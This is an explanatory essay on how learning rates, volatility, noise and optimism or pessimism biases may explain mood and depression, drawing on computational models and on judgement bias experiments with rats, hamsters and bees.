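Suppose q is 1 and r is 100 in one set of fields, while q is 25 and r is 88 in another. The variance of the change in catch from one day to the next is q + 2r, which is 201 in both sets, so the catch typically changes by about 14 grubs. Yet the best learning rate is 0.10 in the first set and 0.41 in the second. The catches show the difference between the sets only over longer periods. Catches ten days apart still typically differ by about 14 grubs in the first set, but by about 21 in the second, where the drift has had time to build up.

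Piray and Daw describe the same clue in terms of autocorrelation. Volatility increases the correlation between successive outcomes, and noise reduces it. In their model, a learner weighs both explanations for its surprises, so the more it attributes to noise, the less change it infers. A learner that couldn't recognise noise would treat every unlucky run as a change for the worse, so its learning rate would rise in noisy conditions, when it should fall.

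Two classic findings suggest that animals do make this distinction. Hall and Pearce taught rats that a tone predicted a moderate shock, then gave some of them a few trials with the tone but no shock. When the shock later became stronger, those rats learned about it faster than the others. The missing shocks had broken a steady pattern, which looks like a change in the world. In experiments on partial reinforcement, by contrast, animals rewarded on only some trials kept responding longer after rewards stopped than animals rewarded every time. Their training had been unpredictable throughout, which looks like noise, so a few more unrewarded trials were weak evidence of a change. Piray and Daw's model reproduces both results, whereas a model that tracks only volatility gets the second one wrong.

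### Do people adjust their learning rates?

In 2007, Behrens and colleagues reported that healthy adults learn faster when conditions are volatile. In later versions of their task, people choose repeatedly between two shapes. During a stable period, one shape pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%. The better shape changes every 20 trials during a volatile period. These experiments varied only volatility, so they couldn't show whether people distinguish it from noise.

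In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) varied both volatility and noise in a game where 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird. The bird's movements created the volatility, and wind that blew the bags off course created the noise. After a miss of a given size, people on average moved the bucket further when the bird moved around more, and less far when the wind was strong. A follow-up with 723 people found the same pattern when they were seeking rewards and when they were avoiding losses. Mice working for electrical stimulation of the brain also changed their learning rates with both volatility and noise.

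Individual participants varied a good deal around these averages. About one in seven clearly responded to noise in the wrong direction while responding normally to volatility, and about one in eight did the reverse. Other experiments have found weaker or contrary effects. McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes*, found that volatility raised learning rates only when noise was low. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* reports no reliable effect of volatility in a task based on the one Behrens and colleagues used. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, people used a higher learning rate in the stable environment than in the volatile one.

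People also misjudge change even when they know exactly how likely it is. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, showed 240 people a series of red and blue balls. The computer first drew from a mostly red bin and could switch once to a mostly blue one. The participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each bin, and after each ball they estimated the chance that the switch had happened.

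Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the blue bin is 60% blue, the red bin is 40% blue and the chance of a switch is 5% per draw, the probability that the computer has switched from the red bin to the blue one is 17%. If the bins are 90% and 10% blue and the chance of a switch is 10% per draw, the probability is 92%. People reacted too much to blue balls in stable, noisy conditions like the first case and too little in changeable, informative ones like the second. Twenty rounds with feedback raised their earnings only slightly, from 84% to 87% of what a perfect reasoner would have made.

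If mood has the same bias, people in stable but unpredictable circumstances will be too easily discouraged by bad luck, and people whose circumstances have changed will be slow to recover. But judging the chance of a switch is a deliberate calculation, and mood may not follow it. In Blain and Rutledge's races, people learned faster when the odds were volatile, but the effect of past results on their happiness did not fade any faster.

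### Anxiety, depression and learning rates

If anxious or depressed people set their learning rates badly, this might help explain why their moods are persistent or easily disturbed. In *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, Gagne, Zika and colleagues (2020) tested 86 people in person, including patients with depression or generalised anxiety disorder, and ran a second experiment online. People with more of the symptoms that anxiety and depression share adjusted their learning rates less between stable and volatile periods, whether they were trying to win money, keep money or avoid electric shocks. In particular, they learned less from better-than-expected outcomes when conditions were volatile, so they would be slow to notice that things had improved.

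Piray and Daw offer a different explanation for such results. Anxious people may underestimate noise, so they treat bad luck as evidence of change and learn quickly all the time. Their learning rates then have little room to rise when conditions become volatile. Fang and Piray's results partly support this. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression had higher learning rates overall, but they adjusted to volatility as much as anyone else. Symptoms accounted for only about half a per cent of the variation in learning rates. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* also reports stronger learning in anxious people.

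The review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* divides studies of anxiety into those that found altered learning rates, those that found poor adjustment to change, and those that found no relationship. The last group now includes a set of eight experiments with 820 people, which found no convincing link between symptoms of anxiety or depression and either learning rates or performance. McCoy and Lawson found effects of anxiety in both of their experiments, but the effects differed. Research on low mood is also inconclusive. *Prefrontal cortex stimulation normalizes deficient adaptive learning from outcome contingencies* compared 43 people with low mood with 40 from the general population and found no overall difference in learning rates, only a tendency for those with low mood to adjust them less for losses.

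A badly set learning rate therefore seems unlikely to explain most lasting low mood. A high rate wouldn't explain it, because mood should then rise after success as quickly as it falls after failure. The formula also assumes that outcomes keep arriving. A starling that has stopped hunting gets no more catches to learn from, so its estimate can stay low however good the fields become.

### Good worlds, bad worlds and the decision to rest

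Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015) modelled this problem in *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*. At each step, an individual either tries or rests. Resting gains nothing. Trying gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. The chance of success is 0.8 in good conditions and 0.2 in bad ones, so trying gains an average of 0.6 per step in good conditions and loses an average of 0.6 in bad ones.

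Conditions switch between good and bad with a probability of either 0.4 or 0.01 per step, so each spell lasts two or three steps on average when switching is fast and 100 when it is slow. The rate of switching itself changes with a probability of 0.001 per step. The individual behaves as if it knows all these probabilities, but it has to work out from its own successes and failures whether conditions are currently good and whether they switch quickly.

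Trimmer and colleagues calculated the strategy that gains the most in the long run. An individual that cared only about the next step would try whenever it thought good conditions were more than 50% likely. An individual following the best strategy sometimes tries at lower odds, because a success could reveal a long good spell that it would otherwise miss.

Failures make the individual rest, and resting produces no evidence about whether conditions are good. During rest, its estimate changes only because it knows that conditions may have switched. The distance between the estimate and 50% shrinks by just 2% per step if switching is slow, compared with 80% if it is fast. Suppose repeated failure has convinced a starling that there is only a 10% chance that its fields are good. Ten steps of rest will raise that estimate to only 17% if the starling believes that switching is slow, whereas a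 single step will raise it to 42% if it believes that switching is fast. The estimate moves back towards 50% in the same way as in Nettle and Bateson's threshold model, with an autocorrelation of 0.98 for slow switching and 0.2 for fast switching.

How long a failure discourages the bird therefore depends on what it has learned about the pace of change, and a long good spell teaches it that change is rare. Suppose three starlings begin with no idea whether conditions are good or how quickly they switch. Each fails four times in a row, one of them straight away, one after five successes and one after 20. If we ignore the tiny chance that the rate of switching changes, Bayesian updating gives these estimates:

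| Successes before the four failures | Chance that switching is slow | Chance that conditions are good | The same chance after ten steps of rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 5% | 21% |
| 5 | 31% | 17% | 42% |
| 20 | 99% | 19% | 25% |

After the failures, the birds with five and 20 earlier successes have almost the same view of current conditions. But the bird with five has seen a short good spell end and suspects another good one will soon begin. The bird with 20 has good reason to think a bad spell will last, so it should wait much longer before trying again. In Trimmer and colleagues' results, too, individuals rested longer after repeated failure if they had begun with 20 successes rather than five. Those that had never succeeded rested longest, so the model doesn't imply that good experiences are worse than none.

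### How often the best strategy goes wrong

After 1,000 steps, the share of individuals trying in each kind of world had settled down:

| Conditions | Slow switching | Fast switching |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 91% | 68% |
| Bad | 18% | 61% |

When switching is slow, nearly one individual in ten rests even though conditions are good and likely to remain so. These individuals are following the best available strategy given their evidence, though someone who could see the true conditions might think something was wrong with them. Most of them entered good conditions fairly recently. The share trying approaches 100% if good conditions last long enough, but a noticeable minority are still resting 20 steps after the improvement.

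The wait between attempts grows with each failure, but not indefinitely, because the individual knows that conditions will eventually change. In the basic model it levels off at 13 steps. Trimmer and colleagues then added a chance that the individual would be forced to try, as when hunger makes an animal forage or friends drag someone to a party. When individuals expected a 50% chance of this at every step, but it never happened, their longest wait rose to 44 steps, because they had less reason to try voluntarily for information they expected to get anyway.

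Forced attempts can also leave an individual inactive just after a success. Without them, an individual tries only when it is already fairly hopeful, so it always tries again after a success. If it is forced to try while very pessimistic, one success may not make it hopeful enough to try again by choice. Trimmer and colleagues' strictest definition of depressed behaviour was resting in good conditions despite having succeeded since those conditions began. Individuals did this in a small fraction of cases.

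*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) examines the value of trying in a related model, where the reward from each option drifts gradually. While an individual does not try an option, its estimate of that option's reward stays the same but becomes less certain. Piray proves that the value of the information from trying never falls as volatility increases and never rises as outcome noise increases. An individual that mistakes change for noise will therefore explore too little when conditions are changing fastest. Noise could prolong low mood in the same way. For example, a novelist who knows that publishers' decisions are largely luck has less reason to send out another book just to see whether her prospects have improved.

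### Why low mood can outlast its cause

If low mood is useful because it prevents wasted effort, it should lift once effort is worthwhile again. Many evolutionary theories of depression leave open why it sometimes doesn't. In Trimmer and colleagues' model, low mood can persist because the individual has stopped collecting the evidence that would lift it, even if the brain is working properly and reserves are adequate. The model also implies that two people can react very differently to the same setback because of what happened to them long before.

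The model won a prize for evolutionary medicine. In *George C Williams Prize 2015*, the judges, Read, Bentley and Haig (2016), suggest that therapy that focuses on a recent divorce or pressure at work might be misdirected if the important cause lies in childhood, and that drugs might have limited effect in such cases. They also say they have no idea how many cases of depression the model explains.

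The link with childhood is the least secure part of the argument, because it depends on the assumption that good conditions are as likely to turn bad as bad conditions are to turn good. If bad spells are usually shorter than good ones, an individual could instead learn from 20 early successes that the world is generally favourable, and a few failures would then discourage it less. Trimmer and colleagues point this out but do not show which assumption is closer to the world in which people evolved.

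Evidence about early stress also doesn't fit the argument well. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* reports that stress in early life leads people to expect more change. The model predicts that people who expect rapid change recover from failure sooner, yet early stress is a well-known risk factor for depression. The model might still correctly explain why inactivity persists, even if it mispredicts who is most prone to it.

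The model also makes the simplifying assumption that resting individuals learn nothing about current conditions. But a starling on its perch can see other birds feeding, and an unemployed person can hear that a friend has found work. Such news should shorten the wait, unless low mood also leads people to avoid company or to doubt that other people's success applies to them. The length of the wait is also hard to interpret, because a time step in the model could represent an hour or a month.

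The model also represents depression only as inactivity, which Trimmer and colleagues acknowledge may be closer to learned helplessness than to a mood. Its setbacks are all small losses from trying, so it doesn't account for a loss as large as a bereavement. It also doesn't cover melancholic depression, in which physical activity falls most severely. Trimmer and colleagues limit their explanation to the more common forms of depression that begin as a reaction to events.

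## When a biased estimate does better than an accurate one

In Trimmer and colleagues' model, the individuals who try when the odds are poor do so in case a good spell has begun. Their estimates are as accurate as the evidence allows, although their behaviour might look optimistic.

People use "optimism" to mean at least three different things. Suppose three starlings each see something move in the grass. The chance of a grub is 20% in each case, a flight uses 1 unit of energy, and all three birds fly down.

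One bird wrongly believes the chance is 40%. A grub is worth 4 units to it, so it expects to gain 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 0.6 units, but it will actually lose 0.2 on average. Another bird knows the chance is 20%, but it is so hungry that a grub is worth 10 units, so its expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. The third bird also knows the chance is 20%, and a grub is worth only 4 units to it. But the movement comes from a kind of tussock it has never searched before, and either all such tussocks hide grubs or none do. If this one does, the bird can search nine more and gain 3 units from each, or 27 in total. Its expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 4 − 1 + 0.2 × 27 = 5.2.

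Only the bird that believes the chance is 40% is mistaken. Houston, Trimmer and colleagues (2012), in *Is optimism optimal?*, argue that calling animals optimistic or pessimistic is often misleading. Researchers may have misjudged what an outcome is worth to the animal, for example by overlooking hunger like the second bird's. They may also have considered only the immediate payoff of an action that is worthwhile in the long run.

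McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, distinguish biased action from biased belief. An individual has an action bias if it makes one kind of error more often than another. It has a belief bias if its beliefs differ systematically from those that Bayesian updating would produce. Mood could therefore shift a detection threshold in a useful direction without making the individual believe anything false.

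### When some mistakes are worse than others

According to error management theory, natural selection favours biases towards the less harmful error. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) describes an example from Haselton and Nettle in which someone walking home sees the grass move. They can cross it and risk a snake bite, or take a long detour. If a safe crossing does no harm and a bite is 50 times as bad as the detour, the detour is better whenever the chance of a snake is above 2%. A walker who correctly puts the chance at 3% should always take the detour, and will look pessimistic because 97% of the detours will be unnecessary.

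The same reasoning can produce apparent optimism. McKay and Efferson imagine a film star who knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances. If he minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap in the face that a 1% chance of success justifies trying, he should approach every woman he meets. He will be rejected 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate.

Behaviour alone can't show that someone has a biased belief. A walker might avoid the grass because they overestimate the chance of a snake, overestimate the harm from a bite, or are too sure that the local snakes are venomous. The experiments in which sad people judged muggings more likely are better evidence of biased belief, since the researchers asked about probabilities directly.

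Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) argue in *The evolution of error* that selection can favour biased beliefs even where a cautious decision rule would work, because brains often can't keep track of all the relevant probabilities and potential losses. A biased belief may take less effort to produce or be faster to use than a full calculation. It may also be easier to evolve from existing mechanisms, even if a better solution is possible in principle. McKay and Efferson agree that biased beliefs can be useful, but only if something limits the individual's ability to form Bayesian ones.

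Without such a limit, an accurate estimate with a well-chosen decision rule does at least as well as a biased one. An individual that knows the true probability can always act as if it were higher or lower, so it can make any choice that a biased estimate would produce. It can also do better, because one estimate often guides several decisions. Suppose the chance of a hawk is 3%, and a starling should flee if that chance is above 2% but abandon its territory only if it is above 20%. A bird that always acts on whatever seems more likely than not would have to inflate 3% to more than 50% before it fled, and would then abandon a good territory too. A bird with an accurate estimate and a separate threshold for each decision would flee but keep its territory.

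This argument doesn't apply if accuracy requires a lot of resources, if the individual can't adjust its decision rule, or if the belief itself has effects, such as intimidating rivals.

### Unknown risks and changeable years

Uncertainty about its risk of dying can also make an animal look optimistic. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2012) show in *It is optimal to be optimistic about survival* that an animal that can't reliably estimate its risk of dying should act as if the risk is lower than the average for its species.

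Suppose a starling's risk of dying at each step is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability, and never changes. The average risk is 0.2. The bird's chance of surviving five steps is 0.9⁵ = 0.590 if the risk is low and 0.7⁵ = 0.168 if it is high, which averages 0.379. A constant risk of 0.2 would give it a chance of only 0.328. A constant risk of 0.176 would give it the same 0.379 chance.

The difference can change what the bird should do. If some food will be worth 2.8 times as much in five steps, waiting is worth 2.8 × 0.379 = 1.06 times as much as eating now. A bird certain that the risk was always 0.2 would calculate 0.92 and eat immediately. Over 20 steps the matching risk falls to 0.130, because nearly all the birds that survive that long are in low-risk places.

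The starling can make the right decision while correctly putting its average risk at the next step at 0.2, provided that it averages its chances of survival when it plans further ahead. If its brain could store only one number for risk, 0.176 would serve it better than 0.2 for this decision, but the best number would differ for a longer plan.

McNamara and others argued in 2011 that environmental variability can select for either optimism or pessimism. The case for pessimism rests on the same effect as Haaland and colleagues' simulations, where a steady payoff of 1.8 could beat an even chance of 0.2 or 3.8 because growth multiplies across generations.

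An observer who thought the cautious individuals were maximising their average payoff would infer that they put the chance of the larger payoff below 45%. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* applies this effect of fluctuating growth to human choices. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar suggests how evolution wired us for "irrational" decisions* gives the example of hunting big game, which may bring home more calories if it succeeds but could leave the hunters' households hungry if it fails.

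Variability can favour apparent optimism if success carries over to the next generation. Suppose half of all parents live in good territories and half in bad ones, but none can tell which kind they have. Their young settle nearby, so a chick raised in a good territory leaves more descendants, say twice as many as one raised in a bad territory. Each extra chick in a good territory then counts double, so parents should act as if their chance of being in one were two-thirds. Like the cautious individuals, they could know the true frequencies and still act this way.

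These effects make laboratory behaviour hard to interpret. Fawcett and colleagues point out that natural conditions are often patchy and persistent, so a decision rule that evolved to exploit those patterns can look pessimistic in a simplified experiment.

### Overconfidence in contests

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who could each claim a prize. If only one claims it, it gets the prize without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both equally, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each individual claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival, but it overestimates or underestimates the rival's strength by a fixed amount and may also misjudge its own.

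When the prize was worth more than 1.5 times the harm from a fight, the population evolved until everyone overestimated their own strength. When it was worth less than a third of the harm, a population in which everyone underestimated their strength was stable. In between, the two types could coexist, and accurate individuals could persist if errors about rivals were small. In a more realistic version, where errors varied in size, overconfidence evolved when the prize was worth more than about 0.7 times the harm, and underconfidence evolved below that. In both versions, greater uncertainty about rivals favoured larger biases.

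Overconfidence helps because stronger rivals sometimes hold back. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and an individual has a 40% chance of winning a fight but loses 4 by fighting, whether or not it wins. If the rival also claims the prize, the individual breaks even on average (0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0). If the rival holds back, the individual gains 10. It should therefore claim the prize, even though it is probably weaker. An accurate individual in the model would not claim the prize because it does so only when it thinks it is stronger.

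However, the model doesn't show that the belief has to be false. An individual that overestimates its strength by some amount makes the same choices as one that knows its strength but is willing to challenge rivals who seem stronger by up to that amount. The bias is useful only because individuals in the model have no other way to account for the prize and the harm from fighting. Johnson and Fowler accept that the bias is a shortcut to the result of a more demanding calculation, and suggest that selection may have favoured it for that reason.

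*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013) argues that such explanations are incomplete. It distinguishes biased beliefs, which can be optimal, from biased outcomes, which are not. It suggests that a full theory might have to explain how the mechanisms behind decisions evolved and what limits they impose. The paper also finds the idea that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better incomplete. Self-deception could still be a real exception to the case for accuracy, if rivals back down from confident individuals and only those who believe in their own strength can look confident. Johnson and Fowler's model doesn't test this because it includes no bluffing.

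### Bad first impressions

Mistakes can also persist because they stop an individual from collecting the evidence that would correct them. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, give the example of someone who gets a bad coffee at a new café. A trainee may have made it, but the customer never goes back to find out. If the first coffee had been unusually good, the customer would have returned and soon learned what the café's coffee was usually like. Impressions that are too low therefore last longer than those that are too high.

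Even a perfect reasoner can end up too pessimistic this way. De Lara extends the snake example to a walker who doesn't know how common snakes are and learns only by crossing the grass. The best strategy is to keep crossing until a snake bite makes the risk seem too high, and then to take the detour forever. Suppose the walker begins by treating every frequency of snakes as equally likely, and the first bite comes on the third crossing. Their estimate should then be 40%. If the true chance is 5% but that estimate makes them switch to the detour, they will never discover the error.

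Lee and colleagues studied how such traps work when the world changes. In their first experiment, 214 adults saw cartoon bees and decided whether to approach each one. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, and approaching a dangerous one lost 3. The dangerous bees had a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and single wings. Some participants found out whether each bee was dangerous even if they avoided it, while others found out only for the bees they approached.

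Many people in the second group adopted an overly simple rule, such as avoiding all bees with two legs. This protected them from stings but cut their earnings from 12 points to 8 in each block of 16 bees. After four blocks, the researchers secretly changed which combination was dangerous. For 21 participants, the change affected only bees they were already avoiding. None of the 21 noticed it, and 19 kept the same rule to the end. A further experiment found that warning people to expect change did not help. This counts against the prediction, from Trimmer and colleagues' model, that people who believe conditions change quickly will soon try again after failure.

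Starting with an overestimate can protect a simple learner from such traps. Suppose a starling can visit a familiar field that always yields 5 grubs or a new one that yields 0 or 16 with equal probability. The new field is better, with an average of 8. The bird always goes to the field with the higher estimate. Its estimate for the new field is the average of its catches there, counting its starting guess as one catch.

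If the starling starts with the accurate guess of 8 and catches nothing on its first visit, its estimate drops to 4 and it never returns. This happens half the time. If it starts with a guess of 24, one empty visit leaves its estimate at 12, and it takes three in a row to bring it below 5. The chance of that happening on the first three visits is 1 in 8, though a later run of bad luck could still drive the bird away.

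If the new field never has any grubs, the false guess leads the starling to make four wasted visits instead of one, giving up 20 grubs instead of 5. So the bias is worthwhile only if the bird can keep using what it finds and new places are good often enough. Berger-Tal and Avgar (2011), in *The glass half-full*, make a similar case for overestimating the quality of a novel environment, where an animal most needs to learn. But the false belief helps only a bird that can't plan to explore. A bird that understood the value of information could start with an accurate guess and still choose to make several visits, like the starling at the unfamiliar tussock.

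### Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones

A bias can also come from a learning rate that is higher for good surprises than for bad ones, like the one that left a learner expecting 15 cherries from a tree that averaged 10. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that such an estimate settles at a value called an expectile instead of the average. The expectile is the point at which the upward and downward corrections balance:

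higher rate × average amount by which rewards exceed it = lower rate × average amount by which they fall short

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated the evolution of 1,000 learners over 200 generations to find out when this might be useful. Each learner made 160 choices between pairs of options that gave either 1 point or −1. Each generation, the 5% of learners with the fewest choices of the better option left no descendants, and the 5% with the most left two each. The two learning rates could evolve separately.

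Learning more from good surprises evolved in every run of most of the environments where the odds stayed the same. Hoxha and colleagues think the bias cancels noise by exaggerating the difference between the options, so that a few unlucky results are less likely to make the learner choose the wrong one. We can check this by calculating the long-run estimates of a learner whose learning rate is three times as high for one kind of surprise as for the other. The true difference in average reward is 1 point in each of these environments:

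| Chance of reward from the worse and better options | Estimated difference, learning more from good surprises | Estimated difference, learning more from bad surprises | Runs in which learning more from good surprises evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 55% | 1.30 | 0.54 | 100% |
| 25% and 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 45% and 95% | 0.54 | 1.30 | 36% |

The explanation works well for the poorest environment, where rewards are rare and therefore informative, and for the richest, where failures are rare and informative for the same reason. It works less well for the middle environment. Either bias shrinks the estimated difference between the options there, yet learning more from good surprises still evolved every time. The bias may help by stopping a learner from abandoning the better option after a little bad luck.

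Frequent change reversed the result. When the options swapped odds every five choices, learners in every run evolved to learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. A learner that has found the better option should then take a failure seriously, because it may mean the odds have swapped.

These learners had to use the same two learning rates throughout. A learner that kept accurate estimates and tracked the uncertainty of each could decide when to ignore a bad result without distorting its estimates. So the simulations show only that bias can help simple learners like these.

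The bias also may not be general optimism. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) tested a language model on a game that researchers had used with people. For options the model had chosen, its learning rate was 0.87 after good surprises and 0.10 after bad ones. People showed a similar but weaker bias. When the model also saw the results of options it had not chosen, it learned more from bad surprises about those options than from good ones. This bias favours the learner's own choices, whereas a good mood should make other prospects look better too.

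### The opposite bias in depression

Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, propose that depressed people learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. Their theory starts from evidence about neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that signals prediction errors. Some of these neurons seem to respond more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones, so together they represent a range of estimates from optimistic to pessimistic. Other research has found that chronic mild stress silences many dopamine neurons in rodents. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that depression mainly silences the optimistic ones.

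In simulations by Botvinick and colleagues, removing the optimistic units lowered the estimated value of an even gamble between winning and losing $1. The altered model also learned faster from losses than from gains, and came to prefer a guaranteed 50 cents to an even chance of $1 or nothing. Some studies have found similar patterns in depressed people, but others have not. Botvinick and colleagues describe the selective loss of optimistic neurons as the most speculative part of the theory. Researchers could test it by recording from dopamine neurons in stressed rodents.

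A pessimistic estimate need not lower mood. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that low mood directly expresses low estimates of future reward, and cite Rutledge and colleagues' happiness equation, in which higher expectations make people happier. But pleasant surprises also make people happier in that equation, and someone who expects too little gets more of them. If a person learns three times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, their estimate for the $1 gamble settles at −50 cents. The gamble averages zero, so their average surprise is +50 cents. With these values in the equation, the pessimist should be slightly happier than an accurate person, because surprises have more weight than expectations. With Keren and colleagues' weights, which favour expectations, the pessimist should be less happy.

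This proposal is also the opposite of Eldar and colleagues' suggestion that people with lasting low mood learn too little from disappointments. Their suggestion explains repeated disappointment more easily than this proposal does, but pessimism less easily.

Botvinick and colleagues ask whether silencing the optimistic neurons could usefully adjust behaviour to the environment. Hoxha and colleagues' results suggest it would help where rewards are plentiful or the odds change very often. In a poor but stable environment, where low mood should be most likely according to theories of mood, learners did better by paying more attention to good surprises. But the simulated learners had to choose one of two options and could never rest, so the results don't show which bias would best help an individual decide whether to try at all.

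## Tests of mood in animals using ambiguous signals

Animals such as starlings can't rate their mood on a scale as people can, so researchers measure their behaviour directly. A judgement bias test measures whether an animal responds to an ambiguous signal as if it predicted something good or something bad.

### Rats and in-between tones

Harding, Paul and Mendl devised the test in 2004. They taught rats to press a lever when they heard one tone, to get a food pellet, and not to press it when they heard another, to avoid 30 seconds of white noise. They then moved some of the rats into unpredictable housing, where up to twice a day, at random times, they did something unpleasant, such as tilting the cage, leaving the bedding damp or putting in a strange rat. The other rats stayed in predictable housing. After nine days, the researchers began to play occasional tones pitched between the two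 familiar ones.

The rats in unpredictable housing were slower to press for the food tone and for the in-between tones closest to it. They also tended to press less often, though with only nine rats this difference could have been due to chance. They did not seem to expect the noise more than the other rats did. On Nettle and Bateson's two axes, this pattern looks more like low mood than anxiety.

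A difference in prior should affect responses to the in-between tones much more than responses to a tone that has always meant food. The slower response to the food tone is therefore hard to explain by expectations alone. The rats may also have wanted the pellets less.

### What a shifted response could mean

Suppose a rat thinks an in-between tone is equally likely to mean food or noise. A pellet is worth 3 units to it and the noise costs it 2, so pressing brings an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the rat should press. Any of these changes would lower that average to −0.5 and stop it from pressing:

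| What changes | Calculation |
|---|---|
| The chance of food falls to 30% | 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 |
| The pellet is worth only 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 |
| The noise costs 4 | 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 |

Only the first is a change in the rat's prior. Playing more tones wouldn't reveal which change had happened, because the threshold formula multiplies the prior odds by the payoffs. Halving the odds of food and halving its value both double the strength of evidence the rat needs.

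One solution is to reward both responses, but unequally. Suppose the left lever gives four pellets after a high tone, the right lever gives one after a low tone, and the wrong lever gives nothing. If p is the chance that the tone was high, the rat should choose the left lever when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 20%. If every pellet loses half its value, both sides halve and the choice stays the same, but a fall in p can still change it. The method isn't perfect, because a very hungry rat might value the first pellet much more than the next three.

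Using two levers also makes it less likely that a tired or distracted rat will be mistaken for a pessimistic one, as happens when one of the responses is to do nothing. Harding and colleagues found no difference between their groups in activity, in how fast the rats ate free pellets or in how much sugar solution they drank, so tiredness and poor appetite are unlikely to explain their result. But with so few rats, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

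### Results across species

*Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals* (Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, 2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species. Each study compared animals under relatively good and bad non-drug treatments, such as enriched and bare cages. Animals under better treatment responded more optimistically, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37). With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen animal from the better treatment would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen animal from the worse one about 56% of the time.

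The results varied widely. Lagisz and colleagues put the heterogeneity, the share of variation between results that sampling error does not explain, at 76%. Some of it seemed to depend on the design of the test:

| Feature of the test | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Choice between two actions | 0.43 |
| Choice between acting and doing nothing | 0.15 |
| Large reward or small reward | 0.49 |
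| Reward or punishment | 0.22 |
| Reward or nothing | 0.05 |
| Signal halfway between the trained ones | 0.25 |
| Signal closer to the bad one | 0.30 |
| Trained signal for the good outcome | 0.06 |

The effect was larger for ambiguous signals than for the trained signal for the good outcome, as expected if mood acts as a prior. It was also larger in tests that offered two actions or two rewards, which suggests that it isn't caused only by sluggishness or a general loss of appetite. But these comparisons are rough, because when Lagisz and colleagues analysed the type of task, signal and reward and the animals' sex together, none had a clear effect of its own, and all four explained only about 7% of the variation.

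Picking the signal with the largest effect in the expected direction from each comparison raised the average to about 0.6. One reason to do this is that the signal an animal finds most ambiguous may not be the one halfway between the others. But choosing the largest of several noisy results also exaggerates the effect.

In *Happy hamsters?* (2015), Bethell and Koyama found that hamsters became more optimistic when they had extra items in their cages and less optimistic when the researchers removed those items. The effect appeared for mildly ambiguous signals but not for truly ambiguous ones, where a change in prior expectations should matter most. The hamsters behaved no differently in tests of exploration and fear, so they had not simply become bolder.

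The evidence from drugs is weaker. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias* (Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2020) combined 557 results from 20 papers on drugs that affect human mood. The average effect was 0.24 in the expected direction, but the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.53, and heterogeneity was 90%. Drugs expected to worsen mood had larger effects than drugs expected to improve it.

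Three of the papers tested drugs that act on the adrenergic system, which helps control the stress response. These drugs seemed to make animals more pessimistic, although the researchers had expected the opposite. After Neville and colleagues removed these papers, the average rose to 0.40 and became statistically significant. They had some grounds for removing them, because evidence about how these drugs affect mood is mixed, but they decided to do so after seeing the results. The drug studies also provide little evidence about what mood tracks, because a drug gives an animal no information about its surroundings.

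### Bees

Researchers have found similar shifts in insects. In 2011 Bateson and colleagues taught honeybees to associate one mixture of odours with sugar and another with a bitter liquid. They shook some of the bees for a minute, as a raiding predator might. The shaken bees were less likely to extend their mouthparts towards an ambiguous mixture that resembled the bitter one. In 2016 Perry, Baciadonna and Chittka gave bumblebees an unexpected drop of sugar solution, and the bees then flew to ambiguous signals sooner. A drug that blocks dopamine removed the effect.

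Both results could reflect a change in motivation, because the tests measured only whether or how quickly the bees responded. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024) addressed this by training bumblebees to enter one chamber for a large reward after seeing one colour and another chamber for a small reward after seeing a different colour. When shown an ambiguous colour, physically stressed bees entered the large-reward chamber less often than other bees. In the model that best explained their choices, the stressed bees had a lower expectation of large rewards.

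This is good evidence that a very small brain can hold something like an estimate of how favourable the environment is. It does not show that bees feel gloomy, since a lower expected chance of reward can change a bee's choice whether or not the bee feels anything. The estimate also seems fairly broad, because being shaken or trapped gives a bee no information about which colour leads to more sugar.

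### When good outcomes make animals cautious

If mood is a simple estimate of how favourable the surroundings are, a run of rewards just before the test should make an animal more optimistic. In *Assessing animal affect* (2018), Jones and colleagues found that rats that had received frequent rewards were more willing to risk a punishment for food than rats that had received few, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

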